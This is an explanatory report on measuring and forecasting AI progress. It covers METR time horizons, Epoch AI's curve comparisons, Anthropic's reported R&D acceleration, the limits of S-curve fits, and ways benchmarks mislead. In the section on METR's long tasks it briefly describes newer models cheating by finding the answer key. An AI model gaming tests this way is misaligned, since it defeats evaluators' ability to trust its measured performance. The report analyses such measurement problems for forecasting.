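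*METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the faster growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Spending on one stage of training can grow faster than the total budget only while that stage is small. METR's older tasks can't test this prediction well because they stop giving reliable values at 16 hours.

### One bend, or two kinds of model?

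In April 2026 Epoch AI revisited the question with more measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. It compared how well eight curves predicted later data.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
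| Bent line | kept only if BIC prefers it to a straight line | Constant, then a new constant |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up, but less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to the growth rate itself |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

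When fitted to a rising series, six of these curves can only show progress holding steady or speeding up. Only the bent line and the two separate lines could show a slowdown, and the list has no S-curve. The comparison was designed to test whether progress had accelerated, so it would be poor at detecting a slowdown.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, so the acceleration was a change in both level and slope. A forecaster who fits a single line to both kinds of model treats the jump as continuing growth. For example, a jump of 4 points halfway through a two-year series adds 3 points a year to the fitted slope, and the forecast overshoots by more every year.

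Epoch AI also checked whether its choice of data points had created the result. A company that releases models more often adds more points to a chart, which can look like faster progress. So it prepared each series in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and a line drawn between the records. Its main conclusions held for all four.

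The fits did not determine the growth rate, because several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the best one. Curves that fit past data almost equally well can give very different predictions for two years later.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit better than a line with a break. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under the benchmark's limits, which are five attempts and no outside tools. Alternatively, the series may have been too short for a break to show. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, and four measures aren't enough to choose between them.

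Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning, so other tasks may not have sped up as much. Comparing reasoning models with other models also can't isolate the cause of the acceleration, because within a few months developers began to use more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. This matters for a forecast because these factors may not all keep growing.

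### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a new rate?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored far higher on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The jump could have been a level shift or the start of a steeper slope.

Anthropic measures acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to its models' scores and dividing the slope after the bend by the slope before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the ratios Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

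The higher ratio depends on a new slope set by one score, because Mythos Preview was the only frontier model after Opus 4.6. The ratio probably also includes progress from before the bend. A slope of 67.4 points a year means a gain of 11 points over two months, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the actual gain at about 8 points, from 153 to 161, based on Anthropic's chart. The other 3 points would appear if the old trend line passed below Opus 4.6, because the new slope is measured from that line rather than from Opus 4.6's actual score.

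Using such a ratio as a forecast greatly changes predicted time horizons. Forecasting AI Futures took roughly the middle of the two ratios, a threefold speedup, which would cut the time horizon's doubling time from three months to one and make time horizons grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A ratio of 1.9 would give a doubling time of 1.6 months and growth of about 190-fold. Forecasting AI Futures warned that the jump might be temporary if it came from extra computing power.

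Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, weighed four explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The first was chance, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, roughly on the industry's trend, so catching up would explain why it looked exceptional only beside Anthropic's earlier models. These estimates aren't independent evidence, though, because they were conversions of Anthropic's own scores, according to a reader's comment under Todd's post.

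Todd's second explanation was an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. An increase like that makes some future progress arrive early, and Anthropic couldn't repeat it every two months. His third explanation was that models were learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors, in which case progress on those tasks would keep speeding up.

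The last explanation was that Anthropic's AI was already making its researchers much faster. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average (a geometric mean). Todd doubted this, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He cited an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Research also needs computing power, so Todd reckoned that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. By Anthropic's own estimate, even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress, whereas Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought chance and extra compute were the most likely explanations but couldn't rule out the others.

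Researchers disagreed about how much AI was helping. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that the claim would mean Anthropic benefited as much from AI as it would from having its staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings. Greenblatt, who wrote the post, thought that very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with him.

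Todd also described an apparent acceleration that can occur without any company's growth rate changing. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Any series that combines groups with different growth rates, or switches between them, can appear to accelerate in this way.

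He said that seeing whether the next one or two large models also beat the trend would settle the question. After a one-off jump, the slope ratio should fall back towards 1 as new models arrive. Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in a period when the old pace would have added fewer than 3, so the jump was a little over 5 points. If models are released at even intervals and the jump comes half a year after the bend, the ratio would be about 1.4 a year after the bend and 1.2 after two years.

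The later estimates of AI R&D acceleration rose instead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi traces them through the system cards Anthropic publishes with each new model. The estimate was 1.5 or more in the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure in November was 1.9.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That judgment applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR said a true figure of 1.3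 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

The evidence for a lasting change in the growth rate, rather than a single jump, came from unreleased models. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores had jumped once at Mythos and otherwise grown at the old pace. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. With these models included, a lasting change fitted the scores better than a single jump. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the newer models were why its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card.

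METR's interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly a break, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also listed reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. For a forecast of the whole industry's frontier, 1.4 is probably the better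 starting point.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part when the break began in late 2025. If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, though it wasn't confident about that.

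Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say only that a redaction existed and whether a conclusion depended on it. The published AECI estimates are therefore only part of METR's case, and readers have to trust its judgment on the rest. METR worked from records and about 15 interviews and didn't test the unreleased models itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

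Anthropic's public and private accounts had already differed in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report contained figures from which METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

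### How long recognition took

In every case so far, it has taken more than a year after a break for anyone outside the company concerned to publish an estimate of it based on more than a few models.

| Break | Estimated date | Early sign | Fuller estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI frontier speeds up by 90% | April 2024 | none | Epoch AI, about 20 months later |
| METR's time horizon speeds up by 40% | October 2024 | METR, 5 months later, from six models | Epoch AI, about 14 months later |
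| Reasoning models on a separate, steeper line | September 2024 | none | Epoch AI, 19 months later |
| Anthropic's models speed up 1.9-fold | October 2025 | Anthropic's slope ratios, 6 months later | METR, 13 months later |

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original paper of March 2025 included an early sign that the time horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. This turned out to be right, but the paper had only six data points for it, too few to rule out a lucky run of models.

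The statistical difficulty of detecting a break explains only part of the 20 months for the ECI. Its trend changed by about 7 points a year, nearly as much as in the worked example of a halving, where a forecaster who doesn't know the break date has an 80% chance of detecting the change within about 11 months. Nobody could have run the test on the ECI in early 2025, because Epoch AI hadn't yet launched the index. Todd remarks that the faster trend began around the time people were saying pretraining had hit a wall.

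For Anthropic, the delay also depended on who could see the data. The company had scores for its new models months before outsiders did, and Models 2, 3 and 4 were still unreleased when METR published. An outside forecaster using only public releases would have had to wait for Anthropic to release those models, or for METR to describe them, before she could tell a new rate from a single jump.

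## Can a curve that is about to flatten be recognised early?

None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared was an S-curve, although many sceptics expect AI progress to follow one. If forecasters could recognise an S-curve before it flattened, they would know when to stop extending the trend.

The usual formula is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here y is the measurement, such as a time horizon in minutes, and t is the date. L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the date on which y reaches half of L. Long before m, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the 1 barely matters and the formula becomes

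y ≈ L·exp(−km) · exp(kt)

The early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential. Early data can determine the growth rate k and the product L·exp(−km), where L is the ceiling and m is the time of the midpoint, but many pairs of L and m give the same product. For example, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. With an 89-day doubling time, curves with ceilings of 100 hours and 100,000 hours produce nearly the same early data if the second curve's midpoint comes about two and a half years later.

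What does change as y approaches the ceiling is the growth rate. Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L), and dividing by y gives the logarithmic growth rate:

(1/y)·(dy/dt) = k(1 − y/L)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of k. At the midpoint, which is half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved and the doubling time has doubled. A claim that a logistic curve has passed its midpoint can therefore be tested by checking whether the doubling time is at least twice as long as it was early on.

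| Date, in early doubling times from the midpoint | Share of ceiling reached | Doubling time, as a multiple of the early one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 11% | 1.1 |
| 2 before | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1 before | 33% | 1.5 |
| Midpoint | 50% | 2 |
| 1 after | 67% | 3 |
| 2 after | 80% | 5 |
| 3 after | 89% | 9 |

The last column also gives the factor by which an extended exponential would overshoot the real curve. At the midpoint the overshoot is only twofold, and METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks alone often makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a forecaster could easily miss the bend. Two doubling times later, about six months at the 89-day pace, the overshoot is fivefold and hard to miss. Even if the curve is logistic, then, a forecaster probably won't recognise the bend until some months after the midpoint.

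The delay matters because long forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, gives an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, they reach one working month 4.8 years after o1. Halving every horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. If horizons instead follow a logistic curve with a ceiling below one working month, they never reach that length.

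### Why early S-curve fits go wrong

The growth-rate test assumes that the slowdown follows the logistic formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the term (1 − y/L) with other functions that also start at 1 and fall to zero at the ceiling. One of them stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is purely exponential until then. The paper plots four such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and they coincide until each gets close to its own ceiling. Even unlimited noise-free data couldn't distinguish them earlier, and the doubling time would give no warning. A shortage that has no effect until a company runs out of something could produce a curve like this.

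Noise biases fitted curves towards early bends. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. A fitted midpoint near the end of the data is therefore weak evidence of a bend, because the method tends to produce one whether or not the trend is bending.

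Sandberg and colleagues give two examples of failed forecasts from outside AI. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds solar power, where forecasts wrongly predicted, year after year, that deployment would level off. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

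### A fit that put the midpoint in June 2025

The first item on Astral Codex Ten's list is a paper about METR's chart. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve, in raw minutes, to the 50% time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, about five months before the last model. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses are about 5 minutes and 18 minutes.

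Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania warned that they had too few models to hold any back for testing, so they had measured the errors on the same 15 models they used for fitting. They also called a comparison in minutes unfair, because METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in logarithms. They said that data alone can't rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth is plausible. *Position*, the version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

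Whether a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes or to their logarithms largely determines which models shape it. METR's older task suite put GPT-5 at 137 minutes and GPT-4 at about 4. A curve that gives both models half their measured value misses GPT-5 by 68 minutes and GPT-4 by 2, and after squaring, the GPT-5 miss counts almost 1,200 times as much. In logarithms the two misses count equally. Nine of the 15 models came out before December 2024 and had horizons of about half an hour or less, so in minutes the other six determine most of the fit. A curve with three adjustable parameters can follow six points closely whether or not a ceiling exists. Criteria such as AIC and BIC penalise the extra parameter, but they can't correct for a choice of units that favours one curve.

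The rest of the curve can be roughly reconstructed from its midpoint. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August. A logistic curve that passes through both and has its midpoint on 6 June has a ceiling of about 210 minutes. The same curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than ten seconds, but METR measured four minutes. This error is more than twentyfold, but at about four minutes it is smaller than the curve's typical error. The curve fits 2025 well while largely missing the steady doubling of the years before.

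Ge and colleagues presented their result as a correction to METR, which they said had fitted a sigmoid and found its inflection point far in the future, but the passage they cite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* contains no such estimate. METR's researchers wrote there that the early part of any logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without evidence of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They kept the exponential because it fitted well on a log scale (R² of at least 0.96) with only two parameters, and they expected a more flexible curve to overfit 11 models. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* later reached the conclusion in its title by comparing a straight line, an accelerating quadratic, a power law that can bend either way and an S-curve on that data. With so little data, the choice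 of curve depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

### How the fit has fared

METR has since measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is almost 40% above the three-and-a-half-hour ceiling, and the older suite gives the fairest comparison because the tasks are the same. The paper, dated 9 February, didn't include Opus 4.5 among its 15 models, although METR's January 2026 table already did. This one model isn't decisive, because METR's interval for it on the newer suite reached down to 170 minutes, which is below the ceiling.

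The readings for later models come from that newer suite, which METR describes as the same method with more tasks. The change raised GPT-5's reading from 137 to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Applying GPT-5's larger proportional increase to the ceiling raises it to about five and a half hours, which favours the logistic curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it only just includes the raised ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, nearly three times the raised ceiling. The models share a task suite, so their errors aren't independent, but four readings in a row above the ceiling, each higher than the last, make a limit near three and a half hours very unlikely.

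For a short time, the growth-rate test seemed to support Ge and colleagues. The doubling time between successive models had lengthened from 89 to 188 days by Opus 4.5, as expected after a curve passes its midpoint. It then fell to about two months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In a note on the limitations of its measure, METR (2026) estimates that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, while the reconstructed logistic curve allows only about a threefold rise. The growth-rate test is useful, but a doubling time calculated from two models is too noisy for it.

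Anyone following the series for 80% success instead could have suspected a plateau. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models. Part of the shortfall came from the fitted success curve, which METR says tends to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% ones. By May 2026, Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, described the 80% chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* as having the same general shape as the 50% chart, at a much lower level.

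Changes in how quickly difficulty rises with task length can also look like a bend in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so on their improved estimates, models pass through this range quickly and then slow down without hitting any ceiling. METR's published values are less affected because they almost exactly match an ability score that Nguyen and Fithian calculate before converting it into human time. Plotting that score would remove most of this problem. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that if METR adds tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, difficulty may again rise faster or slower with length, which alone would change the doubling time.

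### One S-curve on top of another

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that doesn't require progress to have slowed yet. It treats the time horizon h as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve:

h = γ₁ · base(t) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(t))

The base term covers pretraining and other training that doesn't involve reasoning. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the scale of each part. When two quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has levelled off.

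A series of S-curves can combine into growth that looks exponential for a long time. Suppose a new technology arrives every year, and each eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. Each technology's contribution levels off, but the time horizon still grows about tenfold a year, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If new technologies stop arriving, growth fades to zero as the last one matures, and the earlier data contain no warning of this.

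Ge and colleagues' proof covers a fixed set of n S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, all growing from the start. In the proof's units, each curve adds about 1 to the total growth rate before its midpoint and almost nothing well after it, so the growth rate falls from n to n − 1, then to n − 2, and reaches zero after the last midpoint. On a logarithmic chart, the total starts bending downwards at the first midpoint. A fixed stock of technologies would show a gradual slowdown, so a long straight line suggests either that new ones have kept arriving or that the existing ones are still far from their ceilings.

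When fitted to METR's data, the two-part model put the midpoint of base ability at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecasts were similar to those of METR's trend until about 3 July 2026, then levelled off. Its mean squared error was 204, which was better than the 340 for METR's trend but much worse than the 27 for the single logistic curve.

The implied ceiling can be estimated as before. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about six hours on the older suite by June 2026. A curve with its midpoint there would level off at about 12 hours, or 19 on the newer suite's scale. Ge and colleagues had therefore obtained ceilings of roughly three and a half hours and 12 hours from the same models, so the data did little to constrain the answer.

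The newer suite couldn't test this second ceiling directly because its values are unreliable above 16 hours. But the two-part model's timing already looked wrong. It implies a horizon of about eight hours on the newer suite in April 2026, and Mythos Preview, announced that month, reached about twice that.

Evidence from later in 2026 also counts against a plateau. If reasoning had passed its midpoint in June, progress should have slowed sharply by October, yet METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. That finding covers only one company and a benchmark index, so it can't rule out a plateau elsewhere. Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal research tasks, which fits the two-part model better, but the data cover only four months.

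The base term also fits the data poorly, because non-reasoning models have kept improving on the ECI at close to the whole frontier's earlier pace. If base ability had passed its midpoint in November 2024, it should have been growing at much less than half its old pace by 2026.

The version with two dated midpoints can therefore be refuted, and most of the evidence so far is against it. The broader claim is much harder to test. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless significant breakthroughs happen, so anyone defending it can explain continued growth by adding a third S-curve. AI's help with AI research would be an obvious candidate. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

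Their criticism of exponential forecasts is still a good one, because extending METR's line also assumes that something new will replace each technology that levels off. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges this risk, saying that training models to act over many steps might have given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, though it considers the training more likely to raise the growth rate.

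Forecasters can check the components of a trend separately before the overall trend bends. For example, evaluators can run each new model with reasoning switched on and off. If the gains from reasoning are levelling off, the ratio between the model's horizons with and without it should stop growing, even while other improvements sustain the overall trend.

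## When does a chart mislead about whether progress is slowing?

A chart of AI progress can go flat while AI systems keep improving. The benchmark may have no harder questions left, or companies may be holding back their newest models. Benchmark scores also sometimes keep climbing while AI's improvement at real work slows. Statistical tests for a break in the trend can't tell these cases from a real change because they don't account for how the measurements were made, so a forecaster has to check how the evaluator produced them.

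### METR's long tasks run out

METR's method assumes a simple relation between the length of a task and a model's chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(T)

Here p is the probability of success, T is the time the task takes skilled humans, and α is the model's ability. The left side is the log-odds of success, which are 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. β is how much the log-odds fall each time task length doubles. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about three hours, as Naam noted in a September guest post on the blog Noahpinion. Those lengths are 2.4 doublings apart, so β was about 0.57.

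To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model usually fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. The later suite of 228 tasks has only 19 software tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours, and few of 16 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least once and four reliably, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. The resulting interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

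Repeating the same tasks wouldn't add much precision. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have done so about 60% of the time. Six attempts at a task therefore give METR little more information than one, and precision depends mainly on the number of different tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on each of 19 long tasks, and every attempt at a task ends the same way. About 94% of the time, it will solve between 6 and 13 of them. With β at 0.57, solving 13 implies a horizon 6.5 times as long as solving 6. The actual interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13.

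Intervals this wide can hide a slowdown. If horizons had been doubling every four months and slowed to doubling every eight, a model released a year later would land 2.8-fold below the old trend line. The lower end of the Opus 4.6 interval is 2.4-fold below its central estimate. The suite can also create a false plateau. If METR reports "at least 16 hours" for several models in a row and a chart plots each at 16, the line goes flat even if the models are improving.

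Marcus calls the worry that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart a red herring, because the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. That is a good reason to follow the 80% series too, since an 80% horizon of three hours is well within the range METR can measure. But the 80% horizon depends on the model rarely failing easy tasks, so a few faulty ones can lower it. If more than 20% of the tasks at every length were unsolvable, every model would have an 80% horizon of zero.

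The subjects of the long tasks also affect the chart. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks in METR's older suite. There were only six, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The post attributes the result to AI companies being wary of training a dangerous skill. If that is right, a company's progress will look slower on the chart if it holds back hacking ability for safety reasons, and faster if it trains on hacking contests.

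METR's time horizon could stall while ability grows if newer models cheat more often, for example by finding the answer key instead of doing the task, and METR treats cheating as failure. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust. A hypothetical model makes ten attempts at tasks of one length, succeeding honestly in four, failing in four and cheating in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. With β at 0.57, the highest rate implies a horizon 2.7 times as long as the lowest, a difference of almost six months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

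### What METR's November update changes

In the title of METR's 20 November 2026 update on public models, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities still follow an exponential on the new, longer tasks, which suggests that the limit near 16 hours came from the old tasks rather than the models.

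Longer tasks are expensive to build and check. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that benchmarks cost more to create as AI improves, and notes that many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000. For tasks that would take people weeks, METR will probably have to rely even more on expert estimates of human time, and an error in those estimates would shift the whole upper end of the chart.

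Changing the tasks also makes old and new values hard to compare. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously measured models on its new 228-task suite. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, some needed different software to run, and some had been far behind the frontier when they came out. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but growth rates could still change a lot. The doubling time between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 was about 100 days on the old suite and 188 days on the new one. Someone who compared these figures without knowing that the suite had changed could have concluded that the pace had almost halved, although both figures cover the same two models.

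METR has also tried a measure with no longest task to cap the scores. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and people get the same improvement for the same money. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, a figure it considers very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve on the volunteers' 78th record, each with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

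A better model can always score higher on this measure, so scores won't reach a ceiling as they do on a fixed set of pass-or-fail tasks. But the speedrun gets harder to improve as people improve it. If METR started next year's models from next year's record, they might look worse than this year's models for that reason alone.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks over ten business days. One was a version of the same contest, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Tests like these help judge a single model, but they don't extend the old series, and readers can easily mistake a gap in that series for a stall.

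### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

Even when capability rises at a constant rate, scores on a single benchmark rise more slowly near the top. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, the frontier gains 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and a slope α of 3, a model that starts at 1.45 and improves at that rate scores 16%, then 50%, 84%, 96% and 99% in successive years, so its yearly gain falls from 34 points to 3.

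Faulty questions make this slowdown start sooner, and they make it harder to recognise because scores stall well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs that models have to fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems (27.6% of the set), chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly might score only about 84%. On the benchmark in the example above, the formula gives a score of 84% to a model only 0.55 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so if scores were capped there, the chart would not show any progress beyond that point.

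The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Memorised answers can raise a model's score above what it would get by solving the problems, so the same benchmark could understate one model's ability and overstate another's. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Correcting errors in a benchmark can also make a chart misleading. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. If an error makes the official answer wrong, a correct solution scores nothing until the error is fixed. Plotting old scores beside new ones would then show a slow stretch followed by a jump on the date of the correction. The remedy is to test old models again on the corrected problems, if those models are still available.

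The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about 5% on the original problems in July 2025 to 97.6% on the corrected ones in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem. The model later solved that one too, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores on this tier can't rise any further, so its line on a chart will be flat from now on.

Combined indexes such as the ECI handle saturation better than single benchmarks because they can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on old ones, but someone has to build the harder benchmarks in time. If models score near the maximum on most of the tests in an index, the newest models' scores depend on the few remaining tests, and a flaw in one of those can distort the whole index.

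### Unequal units

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(T) with a flexible curve, f(log₂ T), and let the data determine its shape. A model's 50% horizon h is then the length at which β·f(log₂ h) equals its ability α. Differentiating with respect to time gives

growth of log₂ h = (growth of α / β) / f′(log₂ h)

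The growth rate of horizons is the rate at which ability improves divided by f′, the rate at which difficulty rises with task length. If ability improves steadily, horizons grow four times as fast where f′ is a quarter of its usual value, and half as fast where f′ is double. Horizons should therefore grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises with task length.

The evidence for the flat stretch is good. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth. Both statistical models were more accurate than METR's formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest AI models the old and new methods nearly agree. The flat stretch therefore affects only comparisons with earlier years, and can't explain changes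 in the frontier since it passed 30 minutes, around the end of 2024.

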